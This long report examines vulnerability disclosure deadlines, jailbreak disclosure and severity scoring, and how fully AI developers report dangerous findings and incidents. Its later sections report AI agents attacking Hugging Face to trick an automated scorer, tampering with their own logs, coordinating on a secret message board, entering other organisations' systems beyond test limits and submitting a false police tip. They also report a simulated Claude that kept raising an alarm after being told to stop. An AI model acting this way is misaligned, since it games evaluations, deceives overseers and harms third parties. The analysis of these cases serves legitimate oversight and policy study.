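| Project Zero's 90 days | About three months | A fixed but later date | Details after 90 days, and more time to use a flaw already found |

A disclosure deadline means customers will learn of the flaw whatever the software's maker does, though the maker can still decide whether a patch is ready by then. In the incentive model, exposure becomes certain, so the maker gains a few months at most by staying silent.

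### What publication does to repairs and attacks

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq, to study how quickly software makers released patches. It estimated that making a flaw public made the maker nearly two and a half times as likely to patch it at any given moment, if it was still unpatched. For example, a maker with a 1% chance each day of patching a secret flaw would have an even chance of releasing a patch within 69 days. If publication raised the daily chance to 2.5%, that would take about 27 days.

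The data are observational. Researchers chose which flaws to publish and when, and may have chosen ones that software makers would have patched quickly anyway. But the result held in a second data set, and it fits the makers' interest in protecting customers from published flaws.

Publication also helps attackers. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) describes a study, first presented in 2012, that used data from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software. Bilge and Dumitras identified malicious files that exploited known flaws, then searched old download records for those files. If a file had appeared before the flaw became public, attackers had been using the flaw in secret. They found 18 such flaws, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to secret attacks. The attacks had gone on for 312 days on average before the flaws became public.

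After a vulnerability was disclosed, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000, measured by counting new variants of malicious files. Many of these variants may have been repackaged copies of the same attack, although Bilge and Dumitras doubted that this explained the whole rise.

Before publication, attackers had used 15 of the 18 flaws against fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. Publication therefore seems to have turned rare attacks on a few targets into common attacks on anybody slow to update. But those few targets had almost no defence for most of a year, and some may have been very important. Stuxnet, the worm built to sabotage industrial equipment, used one of the flaws.

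Together, the two studies suggest that the threat of publication does more good than publication itself. The threat gives software makers a reason to hurry, and if they finish a patch in time, most users can have it before large numbers of attackers start exploiting the flaw.

### Shorter deadlines in the age of AI

Google is shortening the time its Project Zero team waits before publishing software flaws. Until November 2026, Project Zero gave makers up to 90 days to fix a flaw and then usually waited another 30 for users to install the patch. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) explains the new policy, which is to publish 90 days after the report whether or not there is a patch. The limit falls to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028.

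Silvanovich argues that language models have made attackers more likely to find a reported flaw while the maker is still working on it. They also let attackers compare a program before and after a patch and work out almost immediately what was wrong. An extra month of secrecy therefore protects users very little. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and has no time to negotiate over each one.

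Attackers were already getting faster before Mythos. Bright Defense's *80+ Zero-Day Exploit Statistics* cites figures from the security firm VulnCheck on flaws that attackers are known to have used. The share with evidence of attacks on or before the day of publication rose from 23.6% in 2024 to 29% in 2025. The rise is modest, and the figures do not show how much of it was due to AI.

Makers told Google that an abrupt change would expose users to unfixed flaws. They also feared that they would have to fix the flaws Project Zero found before more serious ones, or that makers who could not meet the deadline would stop trying. Google phased in the change partly for these reasons.

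Anthropic is also shortening its current 90-day deadline. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports made in January 2027. If attackers are already using a flaw, both Anthropic and Project Zero aim to publish within seven days.

Anthropic and Google disagree about whether to withhold technical details after a patch. Anthropic will generally wait another 30 days before publishing them in full, while Google has just abandoned this kind of delay. Anthropic's delay probably still hinders attackers who can copy a published method but would not use a model to analyse a patch. There will be fewer such attackers as capable models get cheaper.

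### Governments that want to know first

Since September 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to its industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about them. The rules also restrict publication before a patch is ready and bar people from giving details of undisclosed flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. The government can therefore learn of a flaw while spies can still use it.

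In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a free logging tool built into a vast number of programs. The engineer followed coordinated disclosure practice and reported it to the Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers maintain the tool. According to Chinese press reports, the ministry then suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months for not promptly reporting the flaw to the ministry as well.

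In a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the ministry shares the reports with China's national computer emergency centre. The centre's partners include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency. Microsoft wrote in 2022 that Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws, and that the rule was a likely reason. This is good evidence that reported flaws can reach the intelligence agency, but no one has publicly traced a particular flaw from a company's report to an attack.

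American agencies also keep some flaws secret for their own use. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in 2017, officials from intelligence agencies and civilian departments decide whether to tell the maker about a flaw. They weigh the flaw's value for spying or law enforcement against the danger to everyone who uses the software, and each year they review every decision to keep a flaw secret. In figures made public in 2025, the intelligence director's office said the government had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten it had previously kept secret. The office did not say how many the government was still keeping.

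The danger of keeping a flaw secret became clear in 2017. The NSA had used EternalBlue, an attack on Windows, for years before losing control of it. Microsoft issued a patch in March, a group called the Shadow Brokers published the attack in April, and in May the WannaCry worm used it to disrupt British hospitals and organisations around the world.

Keeping a flaw secret makes more sense if nobody else is likely to find it. In 2017 the research organisation RAND studied more than 200 attacks on undisclosed flaws to inform such decisions, and estimated that outsiders would discover about 6% of the flaws in a stockpile in a year. If Silvanovich is right about language models, that figure is now too low, and any officials who still rely on it are underestimating the risk.

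The European Union's rule is narrower than China's. Since September 11, 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers to warn national cybersecurity authorities and the EU's cybersecurity agency within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw in their product. They must send more detail within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. The rule does not cover flaws that nobody is known to have exploited. In 2023 more than 50 security experts objected that even this narrower rule would give many agencies details of unpatched flaws, which spies could misuse or hackers could steal. Another weakness, also present in the incentive model, is that a maker that does not look for attacks on its products will have fewer to report.

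AI developers now face a similar problem with jailbreaks. Anthropic promised in June to tell US officials about significant jailbreaks, and it has also agreed to join the government's clearinghouse for software flaws. Its published commitments do not limit what an intelligence agency may do with a jailbreak before Anthropic blocks it. A developer in another country might reasonably hesitate to tell Anthropic about a jailbreak that also worked on the developer's own model.

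### Silent patches and paid silence

A software maker can meet a deadline and still underreport by issuing a silent patch, a fix that it does not describe as security-related. Customers then have less reason to install it quickly, while attackers can still find the flaw by examining the patch. The motive may be innocent. A volunteer may not want to write a security notice for every bug, and a company may hope to give customers time to install the patch before attackers learn of the flaw.

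*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) relays Anthropic's count for Glasswing as of May 22. Makers had patched 97 of the reported flaws, but only 88 of those had an entry in a public database or an advisory. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require makers selling in the EU to publish information about flaws they have fixed.

Bug bounty programmes pay researchers for reporting flaws, but some forbid them to talk about what they found. In 2016 two hackers took data on 57 million of Uber's customers and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty programme and had them sign non-disclosure agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. Federal regulators were then investigating Uber over an earlier breach. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing that investigation and concealing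 a crime.

AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that AI companies are further behind than software companies, because most exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. It praises Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Researchers are not paid, but they don't have to sign a non-disclosure agreement and may warn other developers whose models have the same weakness. The programme does not cover jailbreaks that could help with biological weapons. Researchers must also agree the timing of publication with Anthropic, so there is no fixed deadline of the kind that made software companies act faster.

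AI developers can also patch silently more easily than most software makers, because they can change a filter on their own servers overnight without customers having to install anything. This is good for safety, but another developer with the same weakness learns nothing from it.

### Legal protection for researchers

For years, the main American law against hacking made little distinction between malicious hackers and people testing security. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for security research done in good faith. That policy doesn't stop companies from suing researchers, and a later administration could drop it. An exemption to copyright law that took effect in 2016 also allows researchers to break software locks to test security.

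These protections don't fit AI models well. Someone looking for jailbreaks usually works through an ordinary account and risks losing it for breaking the terms of service. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues called on AI developers to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. That year the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for research on generative AI, partly because copyright law was not the main obstacle for researchers. A developer that closes a critic's account is less likely to have a weakness exposed, so it has less reason to report one itself.

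### How many of Glasswing's flaws have been fixed

Anthropic has published detailed figures on the flaws its models found in open-source software. On November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) counted:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 5,087 |
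| Patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without the outside check, so these may include false alarms. The other 1,862 had passed the check. The firms had also confirmed thousands of findings that Anthropic had not reported, although some were duplicates.

Maintainers had patched 12% of the reported flaws, compared with 6% in May. Anthropic blames a shortage of people to check, report and repair flaws. After the May update, the security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic would not release the details.

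VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the results "a staggering failure". It counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them since early September, when Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 possible flaws. Anthropic counts 629. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, explains that VulnCheck counted entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic also included patches from maintainers who never replied to its report. Anthropic's figure is a better measure of how many flaws are gone.

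VulnCheck also misreads the 1,654 findings marked as duplicates. The label means that Claude had found the same bug twice, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), but VulnCheck takes it as a sign that other people found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. Flaws that were already known are labelled "withdrawn", but so are findings that Anthropic retracted or edited, so the 419 withdrawn entries can't show how often other people found a flaw first.

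VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, has better support for its claim about the burden on volunteers. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor ones. Anthropic's 94% accuracy rate covers only findings that outside firms had checked. In October, Anthropic acknowledged in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates.

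The large number of reports is changing how curl handles disclosure. According to KIberblick, the project has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only in public since October 26. Private reports take up volunteers' time, which curl now reserves for serious flaws.

All these figures exclude the companies that used Mythos on their own products. In May Anthropic said that Palo Alto Networks' latest release had more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. So the April warning seems to have helped companies with paid security teams far more than volunteers, whose software many of those companies also use.

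### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Software makers commonly rate flaws from 0 to 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Jailbreaks had no equivalent when Amazon reported its bypass of Fable 5, and officials and Anthropic could not agree on how serious it was. On June 30 Anthropic proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes a user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, can already do.
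- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack it helps with.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little skill and effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone else could find or obtain the technique.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score very low on capability gain, because every other model tested could write the same exploit demonstration. It might score higher on ease, because the researchers only had to present the task as repair work, although they did several later steps by hand. Administration officials thought the bypass gave access to the model's full cyber abilities, which would score high on both capability gain and breadth. Using the scale could not have settled this disagreement, but it would have suggested giving the same tasks to other models, which could have.

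Anthropic published an early draft of the full framework when Fable returned in July. The draft uses Log4Shell as an example, according to IT Brief New Zealand. A jailbreak that led a model to find that flaw before it was known would have been extremely valuable to an attacker. Today the same jailbreak would count as no gain, because ordinary scanners can find the flaw. A severity score therefore needs a date and should fall as open-weight models catch up.

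In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed a rating system similar to CVSS. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades a jailbreak on the capability it adds, its scope and how easily someone could use it. These criteria closely match those in Anthropic's proposal.

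Even with a common scale, people have an incentive to choose the score that suits them. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as critical or high, while the software's maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. The finder has a reason to overstate a flaw's severity, and the maintainer who has to fix it has a reason to understate it. An AI developer scoring a jailbreak of its own model has the same reason as the maintainer to score it low, and may also want to avoid government restrictions. Someone outside the company should at least check the worst cases.

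Outsiders can do much of this without publishing attacks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports how well eight open-weight models resisted known jailbreaks. The prompts are not public, but approved researchers can examine them.

### Why a capability cannot simply be patched

A software flaw is a mistake, and users usually lose nothing when developers fix it. OpenBSD works just as well without the bug that Mythos Preview found in it. But defenders want the skill that lets Mythos Preview find such bugs, so a developer that trained it away would have a less useful model.

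A developer can instead restrict who uses the skill. A jailbreak is a flaw in that restriction, but it is harder to fix than most software bugs. The repair of Fable 5 showed that blocking one technique can also block harmless requests, and that other techniques remain to be found.

The closest comparison in computing may be Spectre and Meltdown, processor design flaws that became public in 2018. Manufacturers could not replace the chips already in people's computers, and software workarounds made some machines slower. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* notes that these flaws were among only five exceptions the team has made to its deadlines in 12 years. Open-weight models are an even harder case, because users can leave out any workaround.

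A private warning period also makes less sense for a capability than for a software flaw. The period gives the maker time to prepare a fix, but banks, hospitals and software maintainers are the ones who need to prepare for a model that is good at hacking, and they can't start until someone tells them. So there is a stronger case for promptly publishing that the capability exists and how strong it is than for publishing an unpatched flaw. A working jailbreak is more like a flaw, and should stay private for a short, fixed period while the developer tries to block it.

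Disclosure deadlines also work only if outsiders can find the problem. Outside researchers can look for jailbreaks in any model on sale, but they can test an unreleased model, or a version without safeguards, only if the developer gives them access. A developer that gets a bad result from such a test therefore doesn't have to expect a researcher to publish it in 90 days.

Anthropic's ledger of software flaws offers a partial remedy. Before it can reveal a flaw, Anthropic publishes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the details. Developers could likewise publish hashes of their dangerous-capability evaluation results on the day they get them, and give the originals to an auditor. This would make it much harder for them to change or backdate a result, but it wouldn't reveal tests they never ran or results they left out.

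## What the record shows about underreporting by AI developers

To prove that a developer hid a dangerous result, an outsider needs evidence that the company had the result and chose to leave it out. A motive to hide it is not enough. None of the best-known cases from 2025 and 2026 meets that standard. Some companies published late, some made debatable judgements about their own thresholds, and some failed to notice what their models had done. Critics often treat all of these as concealment, but larger fines for hiding results do little to prevent companies from missing problems.

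### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The broadest survey of what AI companies publish is an annual index run by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley and Princeton. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions worth a point each. Most of the questions cover topics unrelated to danger, such as training data, energy use and terms of service.

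Only four of the 13 companies assessed had tested their main model's risks before release and published the results at release. A company that published a few weeks late would not count, so the other nine were not necessarily hiding dangers. Wan and colleagues write that companies generally disclose some risk evaluations but give little detail about their methods, often too little for anyone else to repeat the tests. Without that detail, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a test was weak.

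According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies described their own practices for the index. The researchers compiled the information for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, and then gave companies a chance to clarify their practices.

The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was 40, down from 58 in 2024, but the drop exaggerates how much companies changed, because the researchers made several questions harder and added four companies. Two of the newcomers, xAI and Midjourney, tied for last with 14 points. Most companies scored in both years also lost points, including OpenAI (14 points), Google (6) and Anthropic (5), though the harder questions probably account for some of that. The clearest declines in openness were at companies that stopped publishing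 facts they had published before. AI21 Labs, for example, no longer disclosed how much computing power it used for training, which made it less open but did not conceal a danger.

The unravelling Grossman predicted does not seem to have happened, since Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. IBM came first with 95 points, but it does not make the most powerful models, so it probably had less alarming news to report.

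The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) also examined how 13 organisations document the effects of their models after release, and found uneven progress. It warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour confidential disclosure. If so, the public could learn less even as developers tell regulators more.

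### Cards that came late or not at all

Three releases in 2025 drew particular criticism:

- **Gemini 2.5 Pro:** Google made the model available on March 25 and called it experimental. It published a short model card 22 days later and a fuller one at the end of April.
- **GPT-4.1:** OpenAI released the model on April 14 without a system card, explaining that it was not a frontier model. In May the company put some safety results for it on a web page.
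- **Grok 4:** xAI released the model on July 9 and published a card on August 20.

Google and xAI published their model cards late, but the dates do not show why. A company may delay a card because the results are bad, or because it rushed the product out before the card was finished. Grok 4 is the most troubling case because customers had been using it for six weeks before xAI reported that it had beaten human experts on tests of biological knowledge.

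OpenAI had a better excuse for releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card. Two days later it released a stronger model, o3, with one, so there was little reason to expect a new danger from GPT-4.1. But outsiders had to trust OpenAI's judgement of which models were weak enough not to need a system card.

SB 53 now requires a company to report on a covered model by the day of release, unless it is sharing the model mainly for development or evaluation. A company might still try to delay its report by calling a release experimental.

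Google now publishes more, but still leaves out a lot. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz complained that Google's late-2025 overview of the tests on Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly described tests as informative without giving the results. He also found several such gaps in Anthropic's 150-page system card for Opus 4.5.

OpenAI published system cards for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September. It generally treated GPT-5.5's safety results as a guide to GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model with more computing power for each answer (OpenAI, 2026). It tested Pro separately where it thought the extra computing power could materially change the risk. This approach is sensible if OpenAI chose the right tests to repeat.

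xAI agreed in May 2026 to let CAISI test its models before release, though CAISI keeps much of its testing private.

### How the 2026 incidents came to light

In 2026, several models caused trouble outside their test environments. These incidents show how quickly developers notice a problem and tell others, though they are not findings in the same sense as a test score.

| Incident | When it happened | Who found it | When it became public |
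|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Mainly July 8–13, 2026 | Hugging Face, which did not know the source | July 16; OpenAI took responsibility on July 21 |
| Three cases of Claude entering other organisations' systems | Before the July review | Anthropic, in a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | July 30 |
| A fourth such case | January 2026 | Anthropic, while gathering records for METR | September 9 |
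| Claude sends a false tip to a police website | July 18, 2026 | Anthropic | October 9 |

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had informed law enforcement but did not know who was responsible. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17 to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on July 19. On July 20, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were the attackers, and it said so publicly on July 21.

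OpenAI therefore came forward about a day after finding that evidence. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had earlier failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of test environments. OpenAI acknowledged that, in hindsight, some of these signs could have led it to respond sooner. Poor monitoring explains this better than concealment does, unless it emerges that someone senior understood the signs and kept quiet.

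OpenAI disclosed the rest in stages. By July 30 it had disclosed that its agents had also accessed four other services (Abdullahi, 2026, *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*). On August 5 its staff told a security conference that the agents had built a secret message board. The company published its full 37-page report on August 26. Forlini noticed that the report omitted the prompt OpenAI had given the agents, so readers cannot judge how far the instructions encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI did not answer her questions about the prompt.

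California's lawsuit gives a stronger reason to suspect omission. It alleges more than 80 losses of control, but in September OpenAI had published only six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The two figures may not be comparable, since one report can cover many episodes and some episodes may have been trivial. The court case could show what the other episodes were and when OpenAI's managers knew about them.

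Anthropic started looking for similar incidents only after its rival's embarrassment. Fortune (2026) reported that the company found three in a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In a later letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, complained that Anthropic had not fully answered several questions, including whether it could confirm that these three incidents were the only ones.

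Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the July review used AI agents to search the records and missed a set of runs with internet access. Staff came across those runs in August while assembling records for METR, and found a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found nothing else as serious.

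The fourth incident happened in January, the month before Anthropic published the system card for Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not discover the incident until August, so the card could not mention it. Any duty to report is limited in this way, because developers can only report incidents they know about. Anthropic disclosed the incident within weeks of finding it, but that was still eight months after it happened.

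The false police tip is harder to classify. On July 18 Anthropic set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), and published its report two days later. The police had not known about the tip, which they found in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

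The warning came 81 days after the tip. The published dates do not show when Anthropic first noticed the tip, so it could have been slow to detect it, slow to report it, or both. The case would be much more serious if an internal log showed that staff knew in July.

### System cards before and after June 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have both continued to report on the main dangers since the June export controls. Anthropic's September system card for Mythos 5.1 still covers chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and OpenAI still rates the model's cyber abilities in its card for Astra. If the controls frightened developers into reporting less, their later cards might contain fewer tests or vaguer conclusions.

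Anthropic judges many of its less powerful models mainly by comparison with stronger ones. In its June 30 card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic reasoned that the model did not advance the company's capability frontier, but acknowledged that its alignment risk, though "very low", was higher than that of earlier Sonnets. Anthropic made similar comparisons in July for Opus 5, which it considered no more capable overall than Fable 5, and in September for Opus 5.5.

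Such comparisons save experts' time, and repeating a long biological test on a weaker model teaches little. But if the test of the stronger model missed something, every conclusion based on it will have the same gap. The practice predates June, since OpenAI relied on GPT-5.5's results for the Pro version in April.

A system card can also be less alarming because the model is less dangerous. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 was weaker at hacking and biology partly because Anthropic had avoided training it on relevant material. A developer that responds to pressure by making a safer model is doing what regulators want.

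The companies have changed how they describe borderline cases, but in different directions. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it was not sure that the model needed stronger protections against weapons misuse, but switched them on anyway. Mowshowitz's *Claude 4 You* quotes the company calling this step "precautionary and provisional". In September 2026 Anthropic was unsure whether Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-2, but this time it chose the less strict category and concluded that the model had not.

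The two decisions are not fully comparable, because CB-2 is a much higher threshold than the one Opus 4 might have crossed, and Anthropic already had safeguards against help with known weapons. Still, Anthropic's rewording of CB-2 is a reason to look closely at verdicts that a model falls just below it. Critics can fairly call Anthropic's judgement too generous, as they can OpenAI's reading of its framework for GPT-5.3-Codex, but it was not concealment, because Anthropic published its doubts.

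OpenAI has become more definite in reporting its models' dangerous capabilities. In 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology without definitive evidence, and in 2026 it stated outright that Astra had "Critical" cyber abilities. A company trying to avoid officials' attention would have been unlikely to choose that wording three months after the government restricted Fable 5.

A before-and-after comparison of cards cannot prove what caused any change. The models improved, SB 53 had taken effect in January, and the White House introduced its secret review during the summer. Some tests also stopped being useful. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated AI research had become saturated, meaning models now score too close to the maximum for the tests to tell them apart. A developer that drops such a test loses little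 information. Better evidence of a chilling effect would be a developer dropping a test that still worked, soon after June, and giving the export controls as the reason in internal messages.

### What Anthropic redacts

Besides system cards, Anthropic publishes longer risk reports with some text removed. In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic said it had redacted text that would directly increase the risk of misuse and text that was commercially sensitive "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". In February 2026 it used almost the same wording for its report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

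The first ground is easy to defend, but the second leaves more room for abuse, because bad news about a product is often commercially sensitive and the company decides how much the public would benefit from reading it.

Outside reviewers provide some protection against underreporting. For the pilot report, Anthropic showed METR all the redacted text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that METR's copy of the February 2026 risk report included five passages missing from the public version. METR tries to indicate where such private evidence affected its conclusions, so readers can tell when a judgement depends on something Anthropic has withheld.

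Anthropic also marks some of what it removes. In the contents list of its February risk report, it replaced one appendix's title with "[Appendix redacted]". Readers don't learn the subject, but a regulator knows there is an appendix to ask for. An unmarked omission, such as the missing prompt in OpenAI's August report, is easier to overlook.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw, submitted forms on real websites and got around restrictions on data. Anthropic notified each government agency concerned and briefed the White House. It did not publicly name the organisations involved, partly because they had asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Withholding the names is a reasonable way to protect the victims, but it makes Anthropic's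 claim of "minimal real-world impact" difficult for others to check.

### Bad news that developers published anyway

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is the best evidence against the idea that developers bury their worst results. It came out two months after the export controls, when a cautious company might have kept quiet. Among other things, Anthropic disclosed that:

- it now rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February;
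- it had built an unreleased model, called Model 2, that was more capable than Mythos 5, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported;
- its filters against biological weapons had failed to cover some conversations for eleven months.

The filter failure is the most damaging case. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026, and contractors had 133 million chats without the filters in that time. ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier and that it revised its past estimate of the risk from known weapons. Readers of Anthropic's cards in those months would have thought the protection was more complete than it was, but nothing published suggests that Anthropic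 knew this when it wrote them.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that he had been sceptical of these reports but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed alarming things that it "did not have to disclose". His view depends on the company not silently leaving out the worst, which a reader cannot check from the report alone. A company could admit to several moderate failures to seem candid while hiding a severe one, though there is no evidence that Anthropic did.

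Anthropic has also published results that make its newer models look bad. After the July incidents, it recreated one of them in a simulation to see whether Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 would behave better than Mythos 5 had. The newer models took harmful actions much less often, but still at what the company called "concerning rates". Each time, they had first correctly stated that their environment was simulated, so the result may not predict what they would do in a real network.

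Developers can also overstate danger, since a warning can serve as an advertisement. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) described research that placed Claude in a fictional scenario where Anthropic planned to launch a model that appeared to have failed a safety test. Claude kept raising the alarm after a simulated Dario Amodei told it to stop, and helped an employee blow the whistle. The Bureau questioned what such constructed scenarios can prove and whether the company's incentives influenced them. The lead researcher replied that the results still exposed serious gaps in control and accountability.

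A model that does something once in an invented story may never do it in real use, but a company would want to know that it can. The scenario could also help Anthropic's image by making Claude seem powerful and principled. To judge whether the danger is exaggerated, readers need to know how many scenarios the researchers tried and how often Claude disobeyed.

### What outside investigators added

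OpenAI first said that its models attacked Hugging Face to find the answers to a hacking test. But after studying records from about 1,300 agents, METR and Redwood Research told Forlini that the agents had already worked out how to produce an answer for any task. Their main problem was getting the automatic scorer to accept that they had found the answers legitimately, and they attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the scorer worked in order to trick it. The agents also made a large effort to tamper with the logs of their own actions.

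A model that steals answers inflates its score. If it also rewrites its logs, it can mislead the people who investigate afterwards, which makes the incident considerably more worrying for anyone who relies on such tests. The investigators counted 1,200 agents on the secret message board and about 70,000 messages between them.

OpenAI gave METR and Redwood the records and published its own report on the same day as theirs, so they did not expose something it was trying to suppress. But it had asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. The activity that led to the attack began in May, and outsiders have only OpenAI's account of the warning signs it missed before July 7.

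On August 4, UK AISI disclosed its finding that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a hacking test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic had not reported this. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's safeguards for its public models were switched off.

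The institute was partly reporting its own mistake. It had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, as it normally did in cyber tests at the time, and has since stopped doing so. It published its account eleven weeks before Anthropic released its assessment on October 23.
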